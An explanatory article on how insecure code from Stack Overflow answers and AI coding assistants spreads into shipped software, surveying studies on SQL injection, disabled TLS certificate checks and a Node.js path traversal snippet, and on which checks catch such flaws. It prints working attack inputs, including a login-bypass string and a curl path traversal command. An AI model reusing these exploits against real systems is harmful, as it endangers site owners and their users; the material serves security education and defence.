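# How insecure advice from coding assistants reaches deployed software, and which checks stop it

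## How does coding advice become deployed software?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or explains code. Much as they did with web forums, programmers describe what they need, get a piece of code back and put it into their own program. The code usually does what they asked for, but some of it also leaves the program open to attack, and this doesn't show in everyday use. Insecure advice is any suggestion that works but has such a flaw, whether it is a piece of code, a setting or a package (ready-made code that a program downloads and builds on).

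A bad suggestion can do harm only after it gets into a project, passes any inspection, and reaches a machine that attackers can access. A checkpoint is any step along that route where a person or a tool can catch the flaw.

Coding assistants come in three forms. A completion tool suggests the rest of a line or function while the programmer types. A chat assistant answers questions, often with a snippet, a short piece of example code for reuse. A coding agent takes on the whole task: it reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands by itself. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how each command's output goes back to the language model as new input, so the agent can search for functions to reuse, build its changes and test them. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells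 programming tools, 68% used agents daily at work between May and July 2026 (JetBrains Research, *AI Coding Agents*, 2026). In JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright.

The form of the advice affects how much of the code a person reads. Someone who accepts a completion has at least had the line in front of them. An agent may change a dozen files before anyone looks, and Sun and colleagues note that developers review such changes less and less.

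### A login query on its way to attackers

Take an invented case. A developer at an online shop asks an assistant for a function that logs customers in. The source of the advice is whatever the model learned from, which includes public code, tutorials and forum answers; for an agent, it is also the code already in the project. The suggestion contains this line of Python:

```
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
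```

The text in capitals is SQL, the language in which programs put questions to a database. The line glues together a fixed question and whatever the visitor typed as a name, and the database receives the result as one string. If the visitor types `tom`, all is well. If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the question:

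```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'tom' or '1'='1' AND password_hash = '...'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now holds for any row where the name is Tom, or where one equals one and the password matches. Tom's row satisfies the first half, so the database returns it whatever password the attacker sent, and the shop logs the attacker in as Tom. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry for this flaw, called SQL injection, lists logging in as another user without knowing the password as a consequence, along with reading, changing and deleting data.

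The safe line is no longer than the insecure one:

```
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?", (name, pw_hash))
```

The question marks here are placeholders. The program fixes the SQL first and passes the values separately, so nothing a visitor types can change the query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, shows that, given the same attack string, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. Filtering out suspicious characters is a worse fix. As MITRE points out, O'Reilly is a common surname, and a program that strips the apostrophe records the wrong name.

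Suppose the assistant gave the insecure line. The developer confirms that the right password works and a wrong one is refused, then accepts the suggestion. Next, the developer commits the change, which saves it to the history of the repository, the shared store of the project's files. That history normally shows who made the commit, but it often contains no evidence of the code's provenance, meaning whether it came from that person, a forum or an assistant.

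The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version of the program. In the review, a colleague reads the change and comments on it. Meanwhile, a server builds the program and runs automated checks on it. If nobody objects and no check fails, someone merges the change, and deployment puts the new version on the machines that serve customers.

Bad advice can also enter at deployment. Many teams describe their servers, storage, networks and permissions in files, and a tool sets everything up from those files. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and assistants write these files too. A misconfiguration that lets anyone on the internet read the customer database exposes the same data as the login flaw, even if the program itself has no flaws.

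Once the login page is public, an attacker can exploit the flaw through the form without access to the source code. The attacker doesn't have to be targeting this shop. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers used the same injection string to compromise a large number of web servers running many different programs.

Many projects skip some of these steps. A lone developer can accept a suggestion, commit it straight to the main version and deploy it the same afternoon, so the only check is that developer's own reading of the code.

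### Weakness, vulnerability, CVE

Pasting a visitor's text directly into a query is a weakness, a type of security mistake. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues these types by number in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection is CWE-89. According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, a weakness could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, and a vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to do damage. The shop's query is a vulnerability when it is on a public login page. If it took its names from a fixed list inside the program, the code would have the same weakness, but an outsider could not exploit it. Studies that count suspicious patterns in code therefore measure something different from studies that count successful attacks, and the pattern count can be much larger.

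A CVE is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability. CVEs are convenient to count, but they cover only part of the problem. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the organisations that assign CVEs should not assign one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. A flaw in a company's in-house tool therefore normally gets no CVE, however serious it is. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities under the rules, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those defaults do not. A customer who makes their own database publicly accessible will therefore usually not generate a CVE either.

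### Why code that works can still be insecure

An ordinary test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. For the login function, a developer would test that the right password succeeds and that a wrong one fails. Both the insecure line and the safe line pass these tests. If someone happened to name a test customer O'Reilly, the apostrophe would break the insecure query and might expose the problem. Otherwise the tests miss it, because programmers write them to check the behavior they want and did not think of the attacker's input.

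*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of insecure code passing its tests. Networks split long messages into fragments, which the receiving program has to reassemble. In one setup, the AI model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to do this, and all three passed the full set of public tests. Of 25 attacks on them with a clear outcome, 22 succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the notes given to the model included the rule on overlaps. In another setup, the same model wrote the check, and 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. The tests checked whether programs reassembled messages correctly but not whether they rejected bad ones, so passing them did not show whether a program could withstand the attack.

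Tests can even make code less secure. In the same experiments, a different model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote programs that handle web traffic. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when it had no tests and 42% when it did, because an agent that patches code until the tests pass can introduce a new vulnerability in the part it patches. This result covers one model on one task, and a further setup brought the rate back to 25%, so it doesn't show that tests generally make code less secure.

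Other flaws stay hidden because the code around them is correct. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 170 cases in which agents' code met the study's verification criteria but missed the security purpose of the task. In ten of them, the agent had written a password, signing key or similar secret directly into the source. The login logic around such a secret is often correct, but anyone who can read the file can read the secret. An agent can produce many more working solutions than secure ones. Mawson (2026), in *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code*, reports a benchmark of 186 tasks on which 57% of the solutions from an agent running an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, worked and 11.8% were secure.

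An exploit-based test deliberately attacks a running program to look for flaws that ordinary tests miss. For example, it might send a login page something like `tom' or '1'='1` and record whether the attack works. Sun and colleagues use such tests alongside ordinary ones. They explain that a successful attack confirms the flaw, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that some untried malicious input would work.

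Static analysis, often called SAST when used for security, inspects code without running it. A tool can trace the visitor's text from the web form into the query and raise a warning at the line where they meet. According to MITRE, it may miss the flaw when the query passes through a custom function or an outside library, and it may raise a false alarm when it fails to recognise that the program has already made the input safe. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation for the American standards institute NIST, found that tools caught simple bugs more readily than complex ones.

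Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of real flaws that a check finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that point to real flaws. Say a program has 40 flaws and a scanner prints 50 warnings, of which 20 each identify a different real flaw (these numbers are also invented). Its recall is 20 out of 40, or 50%, and its precision is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Low recall lets flaws through directly, while low precision lets them through more slowly, because developers who have investigated 30 false alarms stop reading the warnings.

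### What two checks catch between them

Most teams rely on more than one check, and the recall of each is not enough to judge how well the checks work together. The example below illustrates this with arithmetic, using only invented figures.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 200 of them insecure, and developers accept 180 of the insecure ones. Human review alone would catch 30% of those 180 flaws, and a scanner alone would catch 50%. If the two catch flaws independently, review removes 54 and leaves 126. The scanner then removes half of those, and the remaining 63 reach deployment.

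If the scanner instead finds every flaw the reviewers find, review adds nothing and 90 of the 180 flaws get through, even though the scanner still catches 90 and the reviewers still catch 54. With this complete overlap, the team would need a scanner with a recall of 65% to get back to 63 remaining flaws. If the two checks never caught the same flaw, only 36 would remain.

Real checks fall somewhere in between, because each check catches some kinds of flaw more often than others. Suppose half of the 180 flaws are injection flaws like the login query, and half are missing permission checks, where a page loads without checking that the visitor is allowed to see it. Reviewers catch 50% of the injection flaws and 10% of the missing permission checks, while the scanner catches 90% and 10%. Reviewers still catch 30% of all flaws on average and the scanner 50%, but about 77 flaws survive, nearly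 all of them missing permission checks. If reviewers instead caught 10% of the injection flaws and 50% of the missing permission checks, about 49 would survive.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Write *a* for the probability that check A misses a given flaw and *b* for the probability that check B misses it. Both vary from flaw to flaw. Even if the checks work independently on each single flaw, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen one is

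average(*a*) × average(*b*) + covariance(*a*, *b*).

When the flaws that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and more flaws get past both checks than independence predicts. The covariance is negative, and fewer flaws get through, when each check is strong where the other is weak.

Littlewood and colleagues tried the rule on data from an experiment in which 27 computer science students read code and 36 tested it. The students worked on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated the chance that one reader and one tester would both miss a fault. For one program it was 19.9%, compared with 19.4% if their misses were independent. For the other it was 17.9%, compared with 21.7%, because the two groups struggled with different faults. For example,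 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of readers missed. Sixteen planted faults are too few to show how large the effect is elsewhere. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), an older study, also found hardly any overlap between the defects found by automated tools and those found by testing, though its tests found few defects.

The railway data also help in deciding whether to repeat a check or add a different one. On the second program, testing missed 49% of the faults on average, while reading missed 44%. Even so, a reader followed by a tester would have missed 17.9% of the faults, compared with 25.3% for two readers in succession.

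## How did insecure forum answers get into shipped software?

Before coding assistants became common, programmers who got stuck often searched the web and ended up on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. One user posts a question, often with the code that isn't working, and others reply with snippets. Readers comment and vote, the asker can mark one answer as accepted, and upvotes earn the author reputation points. Stack Overflow publishes its archive, so researchers can compare the posts with the code of finished programs to see how far insecure advice has spread.

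### From forum posts to Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) made the first large measurement of this kind in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*. They searched 1,305,820 free Android apps from Google Play for code that also appeared in the forum's archive from March 2016.

The researchers extracted the code snippets from about two million questions and answers on Android. They kept only those that call a security library, for example to encrypt data or open a secure connection, which left 3,834 distinct snippets.

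The researchers next separated the secure snippets from the insecure ones. Two reviewers read the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, with a third to settle disagreements, and marked 420 as insecure. They counted only clear mistakes, such as an encryption key written directly into the code. The researchers then used these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new examples. It used only the words and symbols in a snippet and did not analyse what the code does. In its best test run, it found 65 of 84 insecure snippets (77% recall) and wrongly flagged 7 secure ones (90% precision). Across the whole collection, it labelled 1,161 snippets, or 30%, as insecure.

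Finding identical or nearly identical copies of the snippets, a task called clone detection, was harder. Google Play distributes apps as compiled code, which no longer looks like what the programmer typed, so comparing text would not work. Fischer and colleagues therefore converted the snippets and the apps into the same intermediate form and built a program dependency graph for each method, a named block of code. Each point in the graph is an instruction, and an arrow runs from an instruction that produces a value to one that uses it. Renaming a variable or swapping two unrelated lines doesn't change the graph.

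Comparing graphs directly would take far too long for 1.3 million apps. The researchers reduced each independent part of a graph to a list of counts, such as how many instructions of each type it has. They compared two lists, *x* and *y*, with this formula:

similarity = sum of min(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) ÷ sum of max(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

For example, the invented lists (4, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 1) have a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875, because the smaller values at each position add up to 7 and the larger ones to 8. The researchers required at least 0.91, so these lists would not match. Short snippets can still match by accident, so an app also had to contain the same calls to security libraries and the same constants, such as the name of a cipher.

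The search found security-related forum code in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of those examined. Of these, 196,403 (97.9%) had at least one insecure snippet, which is 15% of all the apps examined. The apps with insecure code included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

A single snippet accounts for most of this. It appeared in 180,388 apps, and its central line looks roughly like this:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {}
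```

When an app opens a connection protected by TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. This method is supposed to inspect the certificate and raise an error if something is wrong, but its body is empty, so the app accepts any certificate, including one an attacker made. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi network could pose as the bank's server and read the customer's password. The developer sees only that the certificate error is gone and the app connects.

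Without that snippet, the number of apps with insecure forum code falls to 43,941, or 3.4%. The table shows how much the result depends on the kind of code.

| Kind of code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (TLS) | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 114 | 698 |
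| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |

Copying is hardest to establish for the most common snippet, an empty method. It has no instructions to compare, so the researchers identified it by its name, which Java prescribes. An app would match even if its developer had written the empty check from scratch or taken it from a blog. Most of the apps with insecure TLS code matched code in a forum question, while only 22,040 matched an answer. People who ask questions usually post code they already have, so some of it was probably circulating before it was posted there.

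Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the forum and the apps could both have got the code from a third source. They still think Stack Overflow is the likely origin, because it was the most popular site of its kind and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps. That is reasonable evidence that the forum helped spread the code, but it doesn't show that all 196,403 apps got it from Stack Overflow.

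### Ninety-nine C++ snippets

Some programmers who copy code from a forum answer paste the answer's address beside it. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, used these links to trace C++ code to GitHub. They collected 72,483 C++ snippets from answers that at least one GitHub file linked to.

That number includes many duplicates, because the archive stores the code again each time someone edits the post. After removing exact duplicates, the team had 2,056 snippets to read. The review took 868 hours and found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers. These make up almost 5% of the snippets the team read, which is a more informative figure than their 0.14% share of the full collection. Even trained reviewers found the judgement difficult. Their initial agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and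 a larger group settled the cases by majority vote.

The paper's detailed results list 2,859 GitHub files with a link to one of the 69 answers, though its abstract describes these as 2,859 projects in which developers reused the 99 snippets. (The introduction gives 2,589 files, apparently a misprint.) A file with a link doesn't necessarily contain the flaw, since the developer may have copied a corrected version or only borrowed the idea. Verdi and colleagues searched the linked files for telltale fragments of the vulnerable code and found 287 candidates. On inspection, 253 still had the flaw and 34 had corrected it. For one type of flaw, a loop that never ends, there were 1,539 links and only 4 confirmed copies.

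The count of 253 files is more reliable than the count of 2,859 "projects", but it is surely too low, because the search missed some copies and could not find any that lacked a link. In an earlier survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, about half the respondents said they had copied code without crediting the post.

A few snippets can spread widely because readers concentrate on a small number of answers. The answers in this study had more than 95,000 views on average, and each of the 69 vulnerable ones had about 41 links from GitHub. One vulnerable answer shows how to generate a random string of letters and digits. It was the accepted answer, with a score of 263 and more than 174,000 views. An early version picked from 63 characters instead of the 62 letters and digits. The extra one was the invisible character that marks the end of a string, so the result was sometimes too short. That version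 also used a random number function that is unsuitable for passwords and never gave it a fresh starting value, so the strings were predictable.

Many of the other flaws were milder. The most common label was "bad coding practices", which the paper describes as not exploitable on its own, so much of what the reviewers found was weaknesses rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. Verdi and colleagues reported 174 cases to the affected projects and got 15 replies. Two developers had fixed the flaw, and eight kept the code because they did not expect it to be exposed online.

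The insecure shares of 30% for Android snippets and 5% for C++ don't show that C++ answers were safer, because the samples are too different. Fischer and colleagues looked only at code that calls a security library, where a mistake is likely to matter for security, while Verdi and colleagues looked at C++ code for any purpose. The two studies also counted copies differently. Fischer and colleagues counted Android apps whose code matched a snippet, whether or not the developer credited the forum. Verdi and colleagues counted GitHub files that linked to the forum, so some of those files may not have contained the flawed code.

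### Votes, experts and accepted answers

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the forum's voting system filters out bad advice, as a programmer who knows little about security might hope. The researchers hand-labelled 1,429 answers about Java security whose code appeared more than once on the site. They judged 644 of them (45%) insecure, including 70% of those about TLS.

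Readers couldn't use an answer's score to judge whether its code was secure. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for secure ones, but a few very popular answers can pull up an average. When the researchers compared the whole distributions of scores, they found no significant difference (*p* = 0.97). Acceptance was no better a guide, since askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. The author's reputation didn't reliably indicate security either. Of 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, 71 were insecure. Chen and colleagues point out that people can earn those points for expertise in something other than security.

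Voters reward code that solves the problem they can see. The empty certificate check is short and makes the error disappear, while the proper solution takes more code and some understanding of certificates. The reputation system also encourages people to repost code under similar questions. In the largest group of insecure duplicates, 32 answers contained nearly the same code for trusting every certificate, and askers accepted 13 of them. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a real product. Comments under six others mentioned the danger, and the remaining 25 had no warning.

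Warnings did not seem to discourage copying much either. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one. This is probably because popular posts attract both more criticism and more copying.

This evidence doesn't show whether the forum made code less secure or whether careless programmers preferred it. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) tested this in *You Get Where You're Looking For* by giving 54 students and professional Android developers different sources of information to use while writing security-related code. According to Fischer and colleagues, those who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best and was the least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked. Because the researchers controlled the sources, the experiment is better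 evidence than a survey of finished apps that the source itself affects security. It also helps explain the forum's appeal, since developers with deadlines notice at once when code doesn't work.

### What the copiers said

Bai, Akgul and Mazurek (2019), in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, surveyed developers who had apparently copied insecure code from forum answers. They found these developers by searching GitHub for distinctive lines from answers with well-known cryptography mistakes, then ranking the results with MOSS, a tool that measures how similar two programs are. They sent about 2,250 invitations that did not mention security. 133 developers filled in the survey, and 15 of them also gave interviews.

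Of 43 open-source developers who looked up security code on the forum, 36 described some way of checking it. But in interviews that each covered one specific project, twelve interviewees said they had used forums for the project, and only four of them had considered security when they took the code. One developer described the approach as "Just take, use, and go on."

Eight of the 15 developers said security had not been a priority, and four said they didn't know enough to judge the code. Some thought security was the job of a security team or an outside service. Seven considered the flaw unimportant for their project, for example because few people used the program. They may have been right in some cases, though they were also defending their own work. None had known about the flaw. After the interviews, two fixed it, one deleted the repository, one closed their GitHub account, and 11 changed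 nothing.

The study covers only cryptography and has no comparison group of developers who used forum code safely, so it shows what reasons people give but not how common each reason is among programmers in general. Several of those who copied code wanted to check it but did not know how, which suggests that indifference alone does not explain the copying.

### Corrections that never reached the copies

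Forum answers change after people have copied them. Someone points out a flaw, the author or another user edits the snippet, and later readers get the safer version. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these corrections reach programs that already contain the old code.

They ran clone detection on 1.5 million snippets, in 3.5 million versions, and on the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects in Java, C, Python and JavaScript. They did not rely on links, so they could also find uncredited copies. Their tool recognised slightly altered code in Java and C, but only exact copies in Python and JavaScript. The same code often appears in several posts, so the team had to guess which one a developer had used. They ruled out posts newer than the project's code, then favoured the closest match, answers over questions,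 and popular posts. They tested these rules on 315 pieces of code that came with a link and identified the right post in 96.5% of cases.

About half of the copied snippet versions (2,405) were out of date, and these appeared in 2,109 projects. The researchers found no project that had ever updated a copied snippet to a newer version. An outdated copy is usually harmless, because most edits on the forum have nothing to do with security. By reading comments, edit notes and code changes, the researchers identified 43 projects that had missed a fix for a bug or a vulnerability, including 15 affected by ordinary bugs. The 43 projects are only 2% of those with outdated code, but this count may be low because the method treats a snippet as secure if nobody on the forum ever discussed a problem with it.

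One of the 43 was Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine. In January 2012 its developers added code that matched a forum snippet for handling XML, a common data format. The snippet had a flaw that can let an attacker read confidential files. A forum user eventually noticed the flaw, and the corrected version appeared in March 2021.

Such delays were typical. In 17 cases, the code entered a project before anyone had posted a warning, and the warning came almost three years later on average. Developers are unlikely to keep watching a forum thread that long. In another 12 cases, the warning had been up for more than a year on average when the developer added the code.

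Tools can notify programmers when a package they installed has a new version. Jallow and colleagues found no equivalent for copied snippets, even though snippets need updates for the same reason. After the researchers reported the problems, 33 of the 43 projects supplied a fix. This was a much better response than Verdi and colleagues got, perhaps because these were popular projects with active maintainers.

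### Repeating the studies on newer data

Studies of the forum may go out of date as it changes. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies with more recent archives, and four gave significantly different results.

The changes went in different directions. In a study of Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. In a study of C and C++, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets that met the study's minimum length grew by 30%. Part of that rise may be due to the method. The original software was no longer available, so the researchers had to rebuild the process, and they used a newer version of the scanner. On the old archive, the rebuilt process flagged 15,724 answers, while the original had flagged 11,235.

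DICOS, a tool that detects insecure snippets by examining how posts have changed over time, did worst. Its developers had reported a precision of 91%, but Jallow and Bugiel measured 11% on the newer archive. They had to repair several bugs in the published code first, and they could not reproduce the original number of insecure posts on the old data, so the drop can't be attributed to changes in the forum alone.

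The two results that held came from the 2017 study by Fischer and colleagues and a follow-up on steering programmers towards safer snippets. Both were about Java cryptography. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that cryptography mistakes persist because only specialists can recognise and correct them.

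## How did one flawed snippet reach 1,756 projects and several chatbots?

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed one insecure piece of JavaScript from a post in 2010 to open-source projects and then to the answers of AI chatbots. The code is a small file server, a program that sends files from a public folder to anyone who requests them over the web. It runs on Node.js, which lets programmers use JavaScript outside the browser. These are its central lines, slightly simplified:

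```
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
const fileContent = fs.readFileSync(filename);
response.write(fileContent);
```

The first line takes the path from the address the visitor requested. The second joins that path to the folder the program runs in, which the developer means to share. The last two read the file and send it. If the server runs in `/home/myapp`, a request for `/logo.png` returns `/home/myapp/logo.png`.

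In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". Suppose an attacker requests `/../../etc/passwd`. The join function first puts the two parts together:

```
/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd
```

It then resolves the dots. The first pair cancels `myapp` and the second cancels `home`, which leaves `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the user accounts on a Linux machine. The server sends that file. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the public folder is, because going up from the top folder has no effect and a dozen pairs of dots work as well as two.

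This weakness is path traversal, CWE-22 in MITRE's list. It lets an attacker read any file the server program has permission to open, including the one that holds its environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. The snippet also loads each file into memory before sending it, so a request for `/dev/urandom`, an endless source of random data, can fill the memory and crash the server.

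To repair the code, a developer has to check that the final path is still inside the public folder. Mozilla's documentation for web developers does this in MDN Web Docs' *Node.js server without a framework*:

```
const pathTraversal = !filePath.startsWith(STATIC_PATH);
```

If the path doesn't start with the public folder's own path, the server replies "not found". This check is easy to get slightly wrong. Miggo's *CVE 2023 26111*, an entry in a security vendor's database, describes a similar check in the package node-static that let visitors into neighbouring folders whose names began with the public folder's name. Mozilla's line also compares only the beginning of the text, so if the public folder is `static`, it would accept a path into a neighbouring folder called `static-old`. That would still expose much less than access to the whole machine.

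### Fifteen years of copies and comments

The oldest copy the researchers found is *Node.JS static file web server*, which the user ryanflorence posted in 2010 as a GitHub Gist, a page for sharing a short piece of code. It has 543 stars, a kind of bookmark, and other users have made 204 copies of it.

According to Akhoundali and colleagues, a commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another did so in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. In June 2018 a third commenter warned that anyone could use the code to read any file on the machine. Someone replied in March 2020, "I guess you're not familiar with how path.join works".

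Readers of the Gist were much better at correcting a fault they could see than at correcting the vulnerability. Node.js had renamed a function the snippet used, so the program stopped with an error, and at least six commenters pointed out the new name. One wrote "Fixed the whole code. Enjoy :)" and posted a full replacement that still contained the vulnerable line.

In 2015 the same pattern appeared in a community-written document at Mozilla, which stayed vulnerable until 2022. Late in 2015 it also appeared in a Stack Overflow answer, and later edits to that answer left the flaw in place. In 2016 a developer suspected a problem under a second question but could not confirm it, and readers kept treating the code as safe. One of the two question pages had more than 758,000 views and the other more than 88,000.

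Several Node.js courses also taught the snippet. Among the projects the researchers later attacked successfully, the number adding the code each year rose until 2017 and again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. The researchers call the course only a possible explanation, since the number of developers was growing anyway. But *Servers and environment*, a lesson from another Node.js course, warns against joining paths this way without further checks.

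### Why the attack failed when developers tried it

A developer who doubted the code might test it by typing `http://localhost:8888/../../etc/passwd` into a browser. But the browser removes the `../../` before it sends the request. By default, so does curl, a command-line program for sending web requests. The server receives only `/etc/passwd`, looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing and replies "not found". The developer concludes that the server blocked the attack, although the attack never reached it.

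An attacker can simply tell curl to leave the path alone:

```
curl --path-as-is http://localhost:8888/../../../../etc/passwd
```

Akhoundali posted a command like this under the Gist 15 years after the code first appeared. GitLab's advisory for a different Node.js file server, *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory ('Path Traversal')*, gives the same option as the way to trigger that server's flaw.

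Akhoundali and colleagues believe that these misleading tests are the main reason the flaw survived for so long. This would explain why the commenter who tested the code in 2014 called it safe. The person who replied in 2020 made a different mistake, believing that the join function keeps a path inside its starting folder. A one-line test of the function, without a web request, would have shown that it doesn't.

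### From 40,546 projects to 1,756

To find out how common the pattern was, the researchers built a pipeline that searched GitHub, discarded unlikely candidates and attacked the rest.

| Step | What remained | What the step could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 41,870 files in 40,546 projects | Projects missing from the search results; most forks |
| Static analysis with Semgrep | 8,397 flagged files | Vulnerable files among the 33,436 marked safe |
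| Automatic start | 4,489 running programs | Vulnerable files among the 3,908 that failed to start |
| Attack | 1,756 successes | Flaws that needed a different attack |

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query. The researchers got around this by adding words to their queries from files they had already downloaded, which split one large search into many smaller ones. They still missed some projects, and they did not examine forks, which are users' copies of a whole repository. The most popular vulnerable project alone had more than 5,200 forks.

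The researchers read about 30 popular samples to check whether Semgrep had missed anything, and found no misses. This is weak reassurance, because even 30 files chosen at random from those marked safe could have contained no misses if the miss rate were almost 10%, and 10% of those files is more than 3,000.

The automated check missed some vulnerable projects because they failed to start. The researchers ran the 30 most popular of these failed projects by hand and found that 9 were vulnerable. At the same rate, the 3,908 projects that failed to start would include about 1,170 vulnerable ones, though popular projects may not be typical. Some of the others were too old to run on current versions of Node.js.

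The researchers attacked each program in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine. They put a file with random text in the container's top folder and tried to fetch it through the server. If the text came back, the program had served a file from outside the public folder, so this step produced no false alarms. Plain dots were enough in 1,749 of the 1,756 cases. The other 2,733 programs may still have been unsafe, because the attack used only the path in the address.

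The paper gives 1,756 as the number of both files and projects, but it also mentions 36 repositories with two vulnerable files each, so the number of projects may be closer to 1,720. The search looked for a pattern and did not trace copying, so some developers may have written the code themselves, as may also be true of the empty certificate check in the Android apps.

The paper's median severity score of 9.1 out of 10 is also doubtful. The paper explains the score by saying that most projects were open to both file theft and the memory attack, but it found that the memory attack worked on only 484 projects.

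### Sixty-three repairs

When Akhoundali and colleagues simply asked chatbots to repair the flaw, some answers changed unrelated code or introduced new vulnerabilities. For example, some fixes displayed the requested path in the server's reply, which can let an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. The researchers therefore designed the fix themselves, a rule that refuses any request containing two dots, and had GPT-4 fit it into each program. The typical fix added five lines.

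This produced 1,600 fixes that passed automatic checks, which confirmed that the program still started and responded normally to an ordinary request, and that the attack failed. Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) describes about 1,600 projects as already patched, but the researchers had tested those fixes only on their own copies. 63 projects fixed the flaw in their public code.

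Those 63 fixes came from 464 full reports, a repair rate of 14%. Private reports to 31 very popular projects led to 13 fixes, while 433 public pull requests led to 50. Popular projects are more likely to have active maintainers, so the difference doesn't show that private reports work better. Most of the vulnerable projects got no report because the researchers left out those that were unpopular or no longer maintained.

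Some maintainers rejected the fix because they used the server only for development or testing, and two mistook the report for spam. The researchers respond that an attacker on the same network can also reach a running test server. One of the maintainers who wrote their own fix ran a web development course at a leading American university and added the fix to a newer version of the course material.

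Attackers can read public reports too, so the researchers privately contacted projects with more than 200 stars. A more recent case suggests their concern was justified. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the developer Anil Madhavapeddy opened a pull request to fix a path traversal flaw in a different web package, and within ten minutes his own server was receiving requests that tried to exploit that exact flaw.

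### What the chatbots wrote

The researchers also asked eight chatbots, counting different modes of Copilot separately, to write a file server without outside packages. They made each request ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable answers |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 of 80 |
| Write a secure file server (new conversation) | 56 of 80 |

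GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a secure server, however the researchers asked. Asking for security in a follow-up worked better overall than asking at the start, but ten answers per chatbot are too few to judge much about any one of them. The ban on outside packages also made the task harder, because the chatbots had to write the risky part themselves. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

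Akhoundali summed up the result for Leiden University as "garbage in, garbage out". The chatbots plausibly learned the mistake from public code, since it appears there so often, but the experiment only tested whether their answers were vulnerable. It did not examine the training data or compare models trained with and without the snippet. The paper leaves open whether GitHub projects or tutorials and forum posts had more influence. A model could also make this mistake without learning it from a copy of the snippet, because joining the requested path to the folder is the obvious way to write a file server.

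### Path traversal in newer models

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on a different set of tasks, some of which involve path traversal. The models had to complete a single function, and the instructions did not mention security. The researchers ran ordinary and exploit-based tests on the code.

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's main models had improved strongly on path traversal. In the newest group, released between February and August 2026, at least half of the working code was insecure for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study has only a few tasks for each weakness and did not include Claude. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier work on the same tasks that considered path traversal resolved in both GPT and Claude, but their own results for Google's models show that not every commercial developer has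 resolved it.

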